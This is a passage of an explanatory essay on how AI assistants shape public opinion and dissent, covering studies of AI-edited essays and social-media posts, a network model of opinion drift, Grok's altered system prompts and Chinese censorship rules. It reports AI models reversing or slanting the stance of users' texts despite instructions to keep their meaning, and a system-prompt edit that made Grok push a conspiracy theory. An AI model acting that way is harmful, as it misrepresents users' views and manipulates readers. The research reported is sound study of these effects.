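The lean may protect economic power more consistently, because large companies and investors usually benefit from existing arrangements. The Daily Climate's *AI-generated climate solutions tend to favor small policy changes over bold action* reports on a study in which four chatbots mostly proposed incremental measures. Their answers emphasized what governments should do and played down the responsibility of businesses and investors. A user who relied on them might never consider pressuring a company.

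Users can counter chatbots' lean toward the status quo if they know about it. In the University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026), Wynes suggests asking the chatbot to make the case for doing something new. He also says that favoring the status quo may be very good in other cases, such as giving proven medical advice.

### When convergence is a gain

Convergence of opinion is an improvement if people come to agree because they have better evidence. Vox's *AI could reverse social media’s worst consequence* (2026) makes this case, arguing that the internet split the public into groups with their own versions of reality, and that AI assistants may partly reverse this because they tend to give a common and largely accurate account of the facts. Assistants have talked some users out of conspiracy theories, and AI companies have a commercial reason to be accurate that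 social media companies lack.

The experiments partly support this view. Hewitt and colleagues found that opinions shifted in the same direction as those of citizens who had studied the issues, and Conlon and Schwardmann found smaller errors. Agreement on facts can also help opponents of a ruler act together.

But the gain is likely to be smallest among the people who most need correcting. Scimex's *Can ChatGPT turn a climate change sceptic around?* reports Australian research in which conversations with ChatGPT had small, inconsistent effects on climate skeptics, and the effects tended to fade. The assistant may also give way when a skeptic argues back.

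The main objection is that an error shared by everyone is harder to notice. Vox gives the example of American television in the 1960s, when about 90% of viewers on a given evening watched the news on one of three networks, which relied overwhelmingly on official sources. The public largely agreed on basic facts, but the same arrangement also helped the government wage a war on the basis of lies.

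Better information for each person can make a group more likely to be wrong. Suppose five journalists investigate a government claim independently, and each has an 80% chance of judging it correctly. A majority will be right about 94% of the time. If all five instead ask the same assistant, which is right 90% of the time, and accept its answer, each journalist is more reliable, but the majority is right only 90% of the time. The chance that all five are wrong rises from about 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 10.

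An assistant that was right 95% of the time would be right more often than the independent majority, but all five journalists would be wrong together in one case out of 20. That risk matters most for exposing abuses, because a single reporter or outlet that gets the story right can alert the others, as Channel N did in Peru.

The calculation makes the world without assistants look better than it was, since real journalists read the same news agencies and talk to the same officials, so their errors were never independent. It also suggests that a little independence would be enough to make shared errors much less likely. If one of the five still checks the records herself and is right 80% of the time, the chance that all five are wrong falls from 10% to 2%.

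## Essays written with an assistant

A person can use an assistant without changing their opinion and still produce an essay that doesn't express it, and readers see only the essay. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 Americans to write about whether money leads to happiness. The researchers randomly assigned 45 of them to write without AI and let the other 55 use GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, however they liked.

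Of those 55, 12 refused to have the assistant write any of the essay, 16 mostly asked it for information or criticism, and 27 were heavy users, who generally had it write 40% of the text or more. GPT-4o then classified each essay as arguing that money leads to happiness, arguing that it doesn't, or neutral.

The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among heavy users than among people without AI. This is a relative rise, so it could mean a change from 10% to 17% or from 50% to 84%. The actual shares were probably about 42% without AI and 71% among heavy users, because those values reproduce the test statistic that Abdulhai and colleagues report, assuming their test compared the two shares directly. If so, most people without AI took a side, compared with about 29% of heavy users.

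Heavy users also rated their essays as less creative and less in their own voice. But they were about as satisfied with the result as people who had written alone, so the loss may not discourage them from using the model again.

### Heavy use was a choice

The experiment randomized access to the model, but participants chose how much to use it. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge on their project page that they "condition [their] results on this choice". Someone with no firm opinion about money and happiness has more reason to let a model do the writing, and might have written a neutral essay without it.

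Comparing everyone who had access with everyone who didn't would avoid this problem, but it would make the measured effect smaller. Suppose heavy use raises the neutral share from 42% to 71%, and light use changes nothing. About 56% of the 55 people with access would write neutral essays, 14 points more than in the group without access. With 100 participants, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 15% of the time. An experiment would need roughly four times as many people to detect the effect reliably. Alternatively, it could assign heavy use at random by telling one group to start from a draft by the model.

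The finding is also based on one question and one small model. *How LLMs Distort & Transform Our Language* is a version of the work for the AI conference ICLR. Its abstract describes 50 users and reports the loss of creativity and voice, but doesn't mention neutral essays.

### Measuring how alike texts are

Counting stances leaves out everything else in a text, so researchers also compare texts by their embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, and texts with related content get similar lists. Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers or more, but the invented ones below have two for simplicity.

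| Text | Embedding | Stance on postponing the election |
|---|---|---|
| A: "Postponing the election will protect voters." | 0.80, 0.60 | For |
| B: "Postponing the election will harm voters." | 0.96, 0.28 | Against |
| C: "They are stealing our vote. Meet in the square on Monday." | 0.28, 0.96 | Against |
| C after an assistant edits it: "Postponing the election may weaken voters' rights." | 0.60, 0.80 | Against |

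Cosine similarity measures how alike two of these texts are. It is 1 for identical embeddings and close to 0 for unrelated texts. Because the squares of the numbers in each list add up to 1, the cosine similarity of two texts is the product of their first numbers plus the product of their second numbers. For A and B, that is 0.80 × 0.96 + 0.60 × 0.28, or about 0.94. A and C score 0.80, and B and C score 0.54, so the average pairwise similarity of the three original texts is 0.76. After the edit to C, it rises to 0.90.

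Of the original texts, the most alike are A and B, which take opposite sides, and the least alike are B and C, which agree. The edit made the texts more alike, but one author still supports the postponement and the other two still oppose it.

It also removed the call to meet in the square, the sentence that China's censors would have been most likely to delete. Neither the similarity score nor the count of stances would reflect that loss.

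### Three models edit the same essays

People who write their own drafts and only ask a model to improve them might avoid these effects. Abdulhai and colleagues tested this with 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. An expert commented on each draft, and the student then revised it. The researchers gave the original drafts, with and without the comments, to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, and compared the models' revisions with the students' own.

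The students' revisions changed the embeddings a little, in various directions. The models' revisions mostly changed them more, and in a common direction, toward a region where none of the students' essays had been. One student had given arguments for and against self-driving cars before siding with those in favor. After GPT-5 mini made a general revision, little remained of the arguments against except a remark that the technology is imperfect.

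The models also moved the essays in a common direction when told only to revise them for grammar. The shift was tiny, between 0.010 and 0.013, when they received just the draft, but rose to 0.033 for Gemini and 0.042 for GPT-5 mini when they also received the expert's comments. Many of those comments concerned claims and evidence, which conflicted with the instruction to revise only for grammar. Abdulhai and colleagues also report large shifts after "minimal" edits, but that prompt told the models to rewrite the essay at a similar length, which goes beyond light editing.

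This is somewhat reassuring for a dissident who only wants her spelling corrected, but a small edit can still damage an argument. Another student had concluded that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars, because the perks didn't outweigh the cons. In its grammar edit, Claude Haiku reversed the reason, writing that the drawbacks didn't outweigh the benefits, but kept the conclusion, so the argument no longer made sense.

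The edited car essays tended to favor the technology, whereas heavy users' essays about money tended to be neutral. Models may therefore pull texts toward the position they produce by default on each topic, rather than always toward neutrality. The evidence about the car essays' stance, though, comes from examples rather than a count.

A detection tool classified 21% of the reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2026 as AI-generated, although the conference forbids AI-written reviews and senior colleagues can see each reviewer's name. Abdulhai and colleagues examined about 9,000 papers that each had one such review and one by a person. The AI reviews gave an average score of 4.43 on a scale from 0 to 10, compared with 4.13 from people. (The study's abstract calls this difference a full point, but it is 0.3.) The AI reviews discussed whether a paper was clear or relevant less often, and whether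 others could reproduce the work or apply it at a larger scale more often.

Both reviews are of the same paper, so better papers can't explain the AI reviews' higher scores. Reviewers who break the rules to save time may be more lenient anyway, so self-selection is a problem here too. Still, a reviewer's job is to object, so reviewing is closer to dissent than writing an essay about happiness is. If many reviewers rely on similar models to find faults, they may all miss the same ones. Hadshar has a similar worry about journalists and judges.

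### Better ideas, but fewer kinds

Some of the first experiments on writing with LLMs raised the concern that it makes texts more alike. Padmakumar and He (2024) found that when people wrote with a model tuned to follow instructions, the content of their texts became less diverse. Doshi and Hauser (2024) found that AI made individual writers' stories more creative but less diverse as a group.

Later work on ideas shows the same trade-off. In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026), Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues compared people's and GPT-4's ideas for products that would appeal to college students and cost under $50. Potential customers were more willing to buy GPT-4's products on average, and its ideas were seven times as likely to rank in the top tenth. But its ideas were more similar to each other than people's. When the researchers then applied several measures of diversity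 to data from three earlier studies, AI's ideas were less diverse in all three, by amounts ranging from small to very large.

These comparisons mostly concern what models produce by themselves, so they don't directly measure people who start with an AI's idea and then add their own. They do suggest why people's ideas could stay similar. If the AI's idea is usually better than a person's own, each person gains by taking it, even though the group ends up with fewer kinds of ideas. Similarly, citizens who oppose a policy could each get a stronger argument from an AI, while the government would have fewer different arguments to answer.

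### Whether another assistant would help

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, give reasons to doubt that texts would become more varied if people used several companies' assistants instead of one. They took 100 requests from real chatbot conversations, each with many possible good answers, and had each of more than 70 models answer every request 50 times. When one model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity of its answers exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases.

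Answers from different companies' models were also very alike. Among the 25 models the paper describes in detail, the average similarity between two models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3, from China, and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.81 and used several of the same phrases to advertise an iPhone case. The paper's main example is a request for a metaphor about time. On a two-dimensional map of the embeddings, the 25 models' answers formed a large group around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

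Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) dispute this example in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* They collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 mostly newer models and obtained 2,150 that Jiang and colleagues had gathered from 43 models. A language model then labeled what each metaphor compared time to. Rivers appeared in 80.5% of the new metaphors and 90.2% of the original ones, while weaving appeared in only 3.3% of the original ones. The metaphors therefore had one dominant idea and many rare ones, rather than two main groups, so the concern about sameness remains.

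The choice of topic also matters, because time was one of the least diverse of the 12 topics Schaeffer and colleagues tried. The map was misleading too, since its two dimensions captured only 25% to 41% of the variation among answers. Abdulhai and colleagues' maps of essays also have two dimensions, so they too could make texts look more tightly grouped than they are.

A more important dispute concerns what to compare the similarity scores with. Any two sensible answers to the same request share a topic and much of their vocabulary, so they score well above the 0.11 typical of answers to unrelated requests. Schaeffer and colleagues found that even answers with clearly different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, typically score 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of such pairs score above 0.8. In *Artificial Hivemind*, about 61% of pairs scored that high, even with a setting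 meant to increase variety. So models do repeat ideas, but the excess is much smaller than the comparison with unrelated answers suggests. The least similar pairs of models score 0.71, about the same as typical answers with different ideas.

Neither paper measures how varied human answers to these requests are, so it is also unclear whether people's answers would be more varied. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and the models may be reproducing an old human habit. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online, but set them aside because they suspected that AI had written most of them. Terwiesch and colleagues found AI's ideas less diverse than people's, which is better evidence on this point, though it concerns product ideas.

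The two groups also disagree about the remedy. Jiang and colleagues found that a different method of choosing each next word left most of the repetition in place, and argued for changes to training. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that there is no good evidence that this method increases diversity. They instead tried five new wordings of the request, such as telling the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. All five raised diversity as measured by embeddings. Under the strongest wordings, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that the labeling model could classify. But the number of distinct ideas didn't rise significantly, and more answers were impossible to classify.

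The current text of *Artificial Hivemind* is milder than the passages Schaeffer and colleagues quote from it. It describes the two groups as prominent regions of the map, uses the unrelated answers only as a reference for the scale, and presents training as one part of the solution.

Switching assistants adds little variety if rival models have the same most common answer. Suppose two people each ask for a metaphor for time, and every model answers with a river in 80% of cases. Both people get a river in 64% of cases, whether or not they use the same assistant. If one company's model answered with a river in 80% of cases and the other's with a weaver in 80%, two people using different models would get the same metaphor in at most 32% of cases. The evidence on metaphors for time is closer to the first case, although metaphors may be a poor guide to political arguments.

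Combining assistants is more promising than switching between them. Terwiesch and colleagues found that pooling ideas from several companies' models increased diversity, as did assigning a model different personas or constraints. The best techniques made AI's ideas almost as diverse as people's. But people have to make the effort to use these techniques, and the example of the students in Beijing who ignored free access to foreign news suggests that few would.

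### When the text is neutral and the author isn't

Abdulhai and colleagues infer that the neutral essays failed to convey what their writers thought. But their questionnaires didn't ask people for their views on money and happiness before they wrote, so some of the neutral essays may have been accurate. The experiment found a difference in the stance of the essays, but the writers' beliefs may not have changed.

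In the autocomplete experiments, people moved toward the position in the suggestions, possibly because they came to believe what they had written. Someone who signs a balanced essay might likewise become less sure of her own view later. But the suggestions in those experiments favored one side, so the results can't show whether balanced text pulls people toward the middle.

Neutral texts could weaken dissent even if everyone's beliefs stayed the same. Suppose 100 people who oppose the postponed election each write a letter to their local newspaper. If 42 of the letters would be neutral without AI and 71 with it, readers would see 29 opponents instead of 58. The letter writers would mislead each other about the size of the opposition, much as East Germans did when they hid their discontent out of fear, but without being afraid themselves.

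The example probably exaggerates the effect. Abdulhai and colleagues paid people $8 to write about a question that few of them probably felt strongly about, and none of them had to decide whether to sign a petition or refuse an order. A person angry enough to write to a newspaper would probably notice if her letter no longer sounded angry, and fix it. People like her tend to have low thresholds and would protest early with or without an assistant. The assistant's wording is more likely to survive in letters from people who agree with her but care less and let the model write most of the text. She needs to hear from those people, because in Kuran's group of ten the protest stops at one person if the second doesn't join.

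## Posts edited by AI on a social network

In the example of the 100 letters, editing misleads the newspaper's readers once. On a social network, readers also write posts. Someone who becomes slightly less opposed to the postponed election after reading edited posts will write a milder post, which an AI may then edit before others read it. Small changes to individual posts could add up this way.

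For more than two years, the professional network LinkedIn offered users an AI tool that rewrote their posts before they published them. In July 2026 it announced it would remove the tool, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reports in *LinkedIn adds a ‘seems like AI slop’ button* (2026). Hutchinson's *LinkedIn ditches post enhancement, launches Post Proofreader* (2026) describes the replacement, which shows paying members each suggested change to accept or reject. LinkedIn was worried about low-quality AI text rather than political bias. Users can still paste in text from a chatbot, and the AI-detection company Pangram recently classified 40% of LinkedIn's long posts and 30% of its short ones as entirely AI-generated.

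### Nine models rewrite the same posts

In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI rewriting changes the opinion a post expresses. They gave nine models human-written texts on 13 contested topics, including abortion, gun control, nuclear energy and Donald Trump. The models came from five families: OpenAI's GPT, Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma, Mistral's Ministral and Alibaba's Qwen. In one task, the models turned one-sentence arguments into posts, and in the other they improved posts from Twitter (now X). The system prompt always included an instruction to keep the user's voice and meaning.

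The researchers scored every text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favor) by comparing its embedding with the average embeddings of texts people had labeled as for or against. The rewrites leaned one way on most topics. Gemma 3 12B, for example, moved Twitter posts toward "in favor" on five of six topics and moved posts about atheism toward "against". Models from different companies mostly leaned the same way. The team's summary, *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and colleagues, 2026), lists gun control, marijuana legalization and feminism among the positions the models favored, and atheism and the death penalty among those they pushed against.

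Those results leave out rewrites that ended up on the opposite side from the original, because few users would knowingly publish one. Such reversals were common on some topics. The table gives the share of rewrites that changed sides for one model from each family.

| Model | Against feminism, rewritten as for | For feminism, rewritten as against | For atheism, rewritten as against | Against atheism, rewritten as for |
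|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 61% | 0.4% | 19% | 1% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 59% | 1% | 19% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52% | 1% | 17% | 2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 30% | 1% | 5% | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19% | 1% | 2% | 4% |

Some of the AI edits clearly reversed a post's meaning. One user asked whether the country was so desperate that it would consider a woman over 60 for president. A larger Qwen model turned this into a question about whether people were "ready to embrace the power of experience". Another user mocked the United Nations for its alarm about melting ice and called climate change a hoax. Ministral failed to detect the sarcasm and rewrote the post as an appeal for climate action.

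Other reversals may be errors in the scoring. If hostile posts are mostly anti-feminist, a classifier could learn to score polite posts as more supportive of feminism, and models tend to make posts more polite. The scores also measure how confident the classifiers are that a text is in favor, not quite how strongly its author feels. One writer joked that so many people had asked about his becoming a vicar that he was afraid it might happen. The classifiers scored the rewrite as a shift against atheism, though neither version really discusses atheism. Tsirtsis and colleagues agree that human judges would be a valuable check.

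A model's stated opinion on a topic doesn't reliably predict how it will edit posts about it. Models that expressed a more favorable opinion of a topic tended to shift posts further in its favor, but the correlation was only 0.41. On atheism, the models expressed a positive opinion when asked directly but still shifted posts against it.

Gemma 3 12B's rewrites leaned in favor of both Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton. A tendency to make posts more positive could explain this, while a simple liberal or conservative bias can't. If that is the cause, AI editing would soften criticism of any politician, including one in office. Posts about two politicians are weak evidence for a general rule, but they are more relevant to dissent than posts about nuclear energy.

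### What human readers notice

*How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) used human readers instead of classifiers. In the study, 1,501 British adults wrote a paragraph about each of three political proposals. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another version from the person's notes, full paragraph or rating of the proposal, and the person could edit it until it reflected their opinion. Participants edited the AI version only 23% of the time, usually lightly, and preferred it to their own paragraph in 63% of cases.

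About 10,000 readers then judged the paragraphs without knowing that AI had written any of them. On 100-point scales, the AI versions made their writers seem 4.5 points more extreme in their opinions, 7.8 points more confident and 3.7 points less angry. The three companies' models never had significant effects in opposite directions. In a follow-up, telling the models to preserve the writer's stance did not significantly reduce the exaggeration.

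The same edits can make people on both sides sound more extreme and also shift the average toward one side. Suppose edits move a supporter's post from 70 to 80 on a scale of support, and an opponent's from 30 to 26. Both posts now sound more extreme, and their average has risen from 50 to 53.

Röttger and colleagues found that AI overstated writers' positions, which is harder to reconcile with the neutral essays about money and happiness in Abdulhai and colleagues' experiment. The results may differ because Röttger and colleagues' writers had already chosen a position, while some of the essay writers may have let the model choose one.

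A rewrite can also keep a post's main point but change how strongly it comes across. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, analyzed more than 880,000 texts and found that LLMs kept the core content of the texts they polished but reduced the variation in the complexity of people's writing by 21% to 50%.

Edited text influences its readers. In another experiment by Röttger and colleagues, with 7,996 people, AI-written paragraphs moved readers' opinions 1.4 points further toward the paragraph's side than human-written ones did. One paragraph has a small effect, so it matters a lot whether a social network multiplies it.

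### How a network could multiply a small shift

Tsirtsis and colleagues adapted a model of social influence that Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published in 1990. Opinions run from 0 (against) to 1 (in favor), and people update theirs in rounds:

New opinion = λ × original opinion + (1 − λ) × average opinion in neighbors' edited posts

A neighbor is anyone whose posts the person reads, and some neighbors can count for more than others. Stubbornness is written as λ (lambda). When λ is 0.2, a person's original opinion makes up 20% of their new one and the posts they read make up 80%.

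The AI edits each post before anyone reads it:

Opinion in the edited post = m × writer's current opinion + (1 − m) × ν

Here m is the share of the writer's opinion that remains after editing, and ν (nu) is the AI's neutral point, the one opinion it leaves unchanged. The AI moves the opinion in every other post toward ν.

Suppose λ is 0.2, m is 0.8, ν is 0.7 and people's average opinion of the postponed election starts at 0.45, slightly against. The AI's edits to the first posts move the average opinion expressed in them to 0.8 × 0.45 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.50, a one-off bias of 0.05. After people read those posts, their average opinion is 0.2 × 0.45 + 0.8 × 0.50 = 0.49. They write their next posts with that new opinion, and the AI pulls those posts toward 0.7 as well.

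| Round | Average opinion people hold | Average opinion in the edited posts |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Long run | 0.56 | 0.59 |

By the second round the average has changed sides. Tsirtsis and colleagues prove that the long-run shift equals the one-off bias multiplied by

(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m))

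which in this case is 0.8 / 0.36, or about 2.2. Multiplying 0.05 by 2.2 gives a shift of 0.11, from 0.45 to 0.56.

The long-run average opinion falls between people's original opinions, weighted by λ, and the AI's neutral point, weighted by (1 − λ)(1 − m). Those weights are 0.20 and 0.16 in the example, so the AI has 44% of the influence on the result. The researchers compare the AI to an invisible neighbor whom everybody listens to and who never changes their mind. The average can never move past that neighbor's opinion. The AI can also pull opinion against a ruler. In the example, a neutral point of 0.2 would lower the average to 0.34.

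The result depends heavily on stubbornness (λ). If λ is 0.3, the multiplier is about 1.6 and the average ends at 0.53. If λ is 0.5, the multiplier is 0.83, so the network reduces the one-off bias and the average stays just below 0.5. With m at 0.8, the network amplifies the bias only when λ is below about 0.44. Nobody has measured how stubborn people are about a postponed election.

The proof also assumes that everyone is equally stubborn, that the same AI edits every post, and that everyone has the same total influence on others. The last assumption can hold among friends who influence each other equally, but it fails on a network where a politician has millions of followers and most people have a few hundred. If the most influential accounts wrote their own posts, the AI would probably have much less effect.

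The model assumes that readers never discount a post for sounding like AI, which probably exaggerates the shift. On the other hand, it leaves out the effect on the writers. In the autocomplete experiments, people's opinions moved toward the views in text they had written with a biased assistant.

Banning lies might not remove this kind of influence. *Steering the Herd* models people who learn from each other's decisions, as East Germans did from the turnout at each Monday's protest, while an AI controls how precise each person's own information is. In this model, the AI can make the group substantially better or worse off even if it can't lie or select evidence, knows no more than the people it informs, and acts in full view.

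### Simulations on a real network

Tsirtsis and colleagues also ran their model on a network of real Twitter connections, with about 81,000 users and 1.8 million follower links. In these simulations, stubbornness varied between users, influence was uneven and only some users had AI edit their posts. They based the size of each edit on actual rewrites by Gemma 3 12B. They assigned the starting opinions at random and ran each simulation for 100 rounds.

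In one set of simulations about abortion, 40% of users started out in favor. Without AI editing, the average opinion stayed against, but it became more favorable as the share of users with AI editing rose. The researchers then varied stubbornness and the starting balance of opinion, and compared networks where 60% of users had AI editing with networks where nobody did. The long-run shift was up to 8.9 times the one-off bias. It was largest when the two sides were nearly equal and the AI favored the smaller one. If the bias is very small, even a shift 8.9 times as large can be small.

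In another version, people became less likely to use AI as their opinions grew stronger. The stronger this tendency was, the further the average opinion moved toward the AI's side. A shift could therefore happen even if people who feel strongly about a ruler write their own posts.

These are simulations, and nobody has observed AI editing change public opinion on a real network. They used real follower links but invented values for the users' opinions and stubbornness. The rounds don't correspond to any length of time, so a simulated shift could represent a month or twenty years. Testing the model would require something like a platform giving the editing tool to randomly chosen communities and then surveying everyone in them, including people who never used it.

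### The average can move while disagreement stays the same

The proof concerns only the average opinion, which can shift without people's opinions converging. Suppose four citizens read each other's posts about the postponed election, and each weights all four posts equally, including their own. The other numbers are the same as before.

| | Original opinion | Long run without AI | Long run with AI |
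|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Ben | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| Carla | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| David | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| Average | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| Gap between highest and lowest | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| People below 0.5 (against) | 2 | 3 | 0 |

Reading each other's posts brings the four much closer together. The AI then moves all of them by the same amount, which doesn't narrow the gap any further but is enough to leave nobody on the "against" side.

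In this model, AI editing reduces disagreement between two camps divided into echo chambers, but has no effect on disagreement when everyone reads everyone. Suppose the camps start at 0.2 and 0.7 and each reads only its own members' posts. Without AI, they stay 0.5 apart. If both camps use the AI, the first ends at about 0.42 and the second stays at 0.7, so the gap falls to about 0.28.

Real editing could increase disagreement instead. In the equations, the AI pulls both sides toward one neutral point, but Röttger and colleagues' readers thought that AI made writers sound more extreme. If editing makes supporters sound more enthusiastic and opponents angrier or more certain, people who mostly read posts from their own side could move further apart. Greater certainty is more likely than greater anger, because those readers also noticed that AI reduced anger.

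### One line in Grok's instructions

A platform can influence the political slant of an AI's edits. When Tsirtsis and colleagues added a sentence to Gemma 3 12B's system prompt saying that it supported liberal or conservative views, the model's edits shifted toward those views. As the sentence became more conservative, the model's lean in favor of abortion weakened and eventually reversed.

They also examined "Explain this post", a feature that X has deployed. A user who clicks it gets background on someone else's post from Grok, the assistant built into X. Grok doesn't change the post, but its explanation may affect how readers interpret it. X had published the instructions behind the feature, so the researchers could give them to Grok themselves.

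The study used 78 posts about abortion written in 2016, half pro-choice and half pro-life, each from a different account. Grok explained each post five times, in three bullet points each time, which produced 1,170 claims. GPT-5.4 then classified each claim as supporting abortion, opposing it or neutral.

When Grok explained pro-choice posts, 35% of its claims supported the post's side and 10% opposed it. For pro-life posts, more than half supported the post's side and 4% opposed it. After adjusting for repeated explanations of the same posts, Grok was 24 percentage points more likely to support a pro-life post than a pro-choice one, with a 95% interval from 9 to 38 points.

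That difference alone doesn't prove that Grok was biased, because the two sets of posts might have called for different explanations. For instance, if the pro-life posts made more factual claims, Grok would have had more facts to add in their support. The next test avoids this problem by using the same posts throughout.

The researchers removed the four guidelines in X's instructions one at a time. Only one significantly affected Grok's tendency to support pro-life posts more than pro-choice ones. It told Grok to "provide truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary, but remain objective" ("based" is internet slang for saying what one thinks regardless of who disapproves). Including this line increased the tendency by about 20 points. Without it, the remaining tendency was no longer statistically significant.

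The line doesn't mention abortion. X deliberately gave every explanation the same attitude, but the lean on abortion may have been a side effect. Perhaps Grok treated the pro-choice view as mainstream and challenged it for that reason. If so, this case would fall somewhere between steering and the unplanned convergence that comes from training. An owner who did want such a lean could get it with an equally general line and deny having meant it. Regulation doesn't yet address this kind of influence, according to the University of Oxford's *AI tools that can steer public opinion fall outside current regulation*.

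The audit measured Grok's claims, not their effect on readers. People do react to AI text placed among other users' posts. *AI summaries in social media improve dialogue but reduce engagement* (Heseltine, Bail and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments on simulated social media in which AI summaries improved the quality of users' comments. It would take a separate test to find out whether a slanted explanation changes anyone's opinion of abortion or of a president. The posts in the audit were also ten years old and on one topic, so the lean might be weaker, or go the other way, on posts about a current election.

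## Owners and governments that change what assistants say

The instruction to challenge mainstream narratives may have accidentally biased Grok's explanations of abortion posts. Other changes to assistants have been deliberate. In May 2025, someone at xAI, the Elon Musk company that develops Grok, rewrote Grok's instructions to push a claim about South Africa. Chinese law requires companies to keep their assistants within political limits. The US government now sets political neutrality requirements for the LLMs it buys.

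### Grok's instructions in 2025

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, an employee changed the system prompt of the version of Grok that answers users on X, according to BetaNews' *Elon Musk’s xAI admits Grok AI was manipulated*. Grok then repeatedly brought up "white genocide" in South Africa, a conspiracy theory about the extermination of white South Africans, even when people had asked about something else, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

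In a statement that IT-Online reprinted, xAI said an unauthorized change had made Grok give "a specific response on a political topic". The change had bypassed the company's normal code review. xAI did not disclose who made it or how, according to *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*. Grok's replies to users included the claim that its prompt required it to "accept the narrative" as real and mention it even in unrelated answers. That may be true, but LLMs often make things up, including about themselves.

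Users noticed the edit at once because it made Grok bring up South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. If the instruction had applied only to questions about South Africa, it might have lasted much longer. xAI published its explanation on May 16, two days after the change, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). The company had also blamed an unauthorized change for an incident in February.

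xAI promised extra checks on prompt changes and constant monitoring. It also began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, so that anyone could read and comment on them. Published prompts are useful to outsiders, and the audit of Grok's post explanations depended on them. But they don't reveal changes made through training, and readers have to trust that the published prompt is the one in use.

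*Position* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026) recounts that Musk had publicly promised to "fix" Grok answers he disagreed with, on subjects such as left-wing violence and non-binary gender. Grok's tone soon shifted, apparently because of changes to its system prompt. The changes that led to the July episodes were not the work of a rogue employee. One new instruction, to be more "politically incorrect", contributed to answers that praised Hitler. xAI then reversed the prompt changes.

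Ball and Hackemann treat the May episode as part of the same effort to promote Musk's politics, which contradicts xAI's account. The company has released too little evidence to show which account is correct. Either way, one short edit reached everyone who used Grok on X. Users could complain or switch to another assistant, but people who stayed on X could still see Grok's replies to others.

xAI's later disclosures have been uneven. It released Grok 4 without a system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's tests and risks, according to Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*. The card it eventually published acknowledged political bias but gave no meaningful detail about reducing it. The card for Grok 4.1 doesn't contain the word "bias".

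### What Chinese law requires

Chinese law requires companies to control what their assistants say, so public complaints are unlikely to reverse the changes there. Rules in force since August 15, 2023 require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines social stability. Companies whose services could influence public opinion or mobilize people must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before release.

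*Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) describes how the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, enforces these rules by auditing models' answers to politically sensitive questions and running enforcement campaigns. After a campaign from April to July 2025, the regulator reported that the company BaiChuan had stopped using "questionable data sources" for its models and that other companies had become better at blocking sensitive content.

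The regulator reportedly also makes developers prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions to test whether their models' answers are safe. Ball and Hackemann add that developers need a second list of 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must refuse. About half of those concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Some controls act after a model has written its answer. *Financial Times* journalists watched a Chinese model called Yi-large write an answer critical of President Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal, presumably because a separate filter had caught it.

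Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, in 100 separate conversations per model. They took the questions from events censored on social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked. When they asked in Chinese, BaiChuan's model refused 60% of the questions, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The five models from outside China refused between 0% and 2.8%.

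Users can tell from a refusal that something is missing, but not from a wrong answer. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the foreign models. BaiChuan and ChatGLM were no worse than the foreign models on this measure. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize winner whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. Another explained China's internet controls without mentioning the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign sites. The omission looks like censorship, but the description of Liu could be an ordinary error by a model trained on little text about him.

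Pan and Xu caution that their comparison can't prove that regulation caused the differences. Chinese models might refuse more because they were trained on already censored text, or because they were less capable. But the gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, which suggests that lower capability isn't the main reason. ChatGLM, which refused least, came out before the 2023 rules took effect, but its academic origins might explain its openness equally well. Three of the four Chinese models date from 2023, so the exact rates are probably out of date.

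### Do the models refuse what the censors delete?

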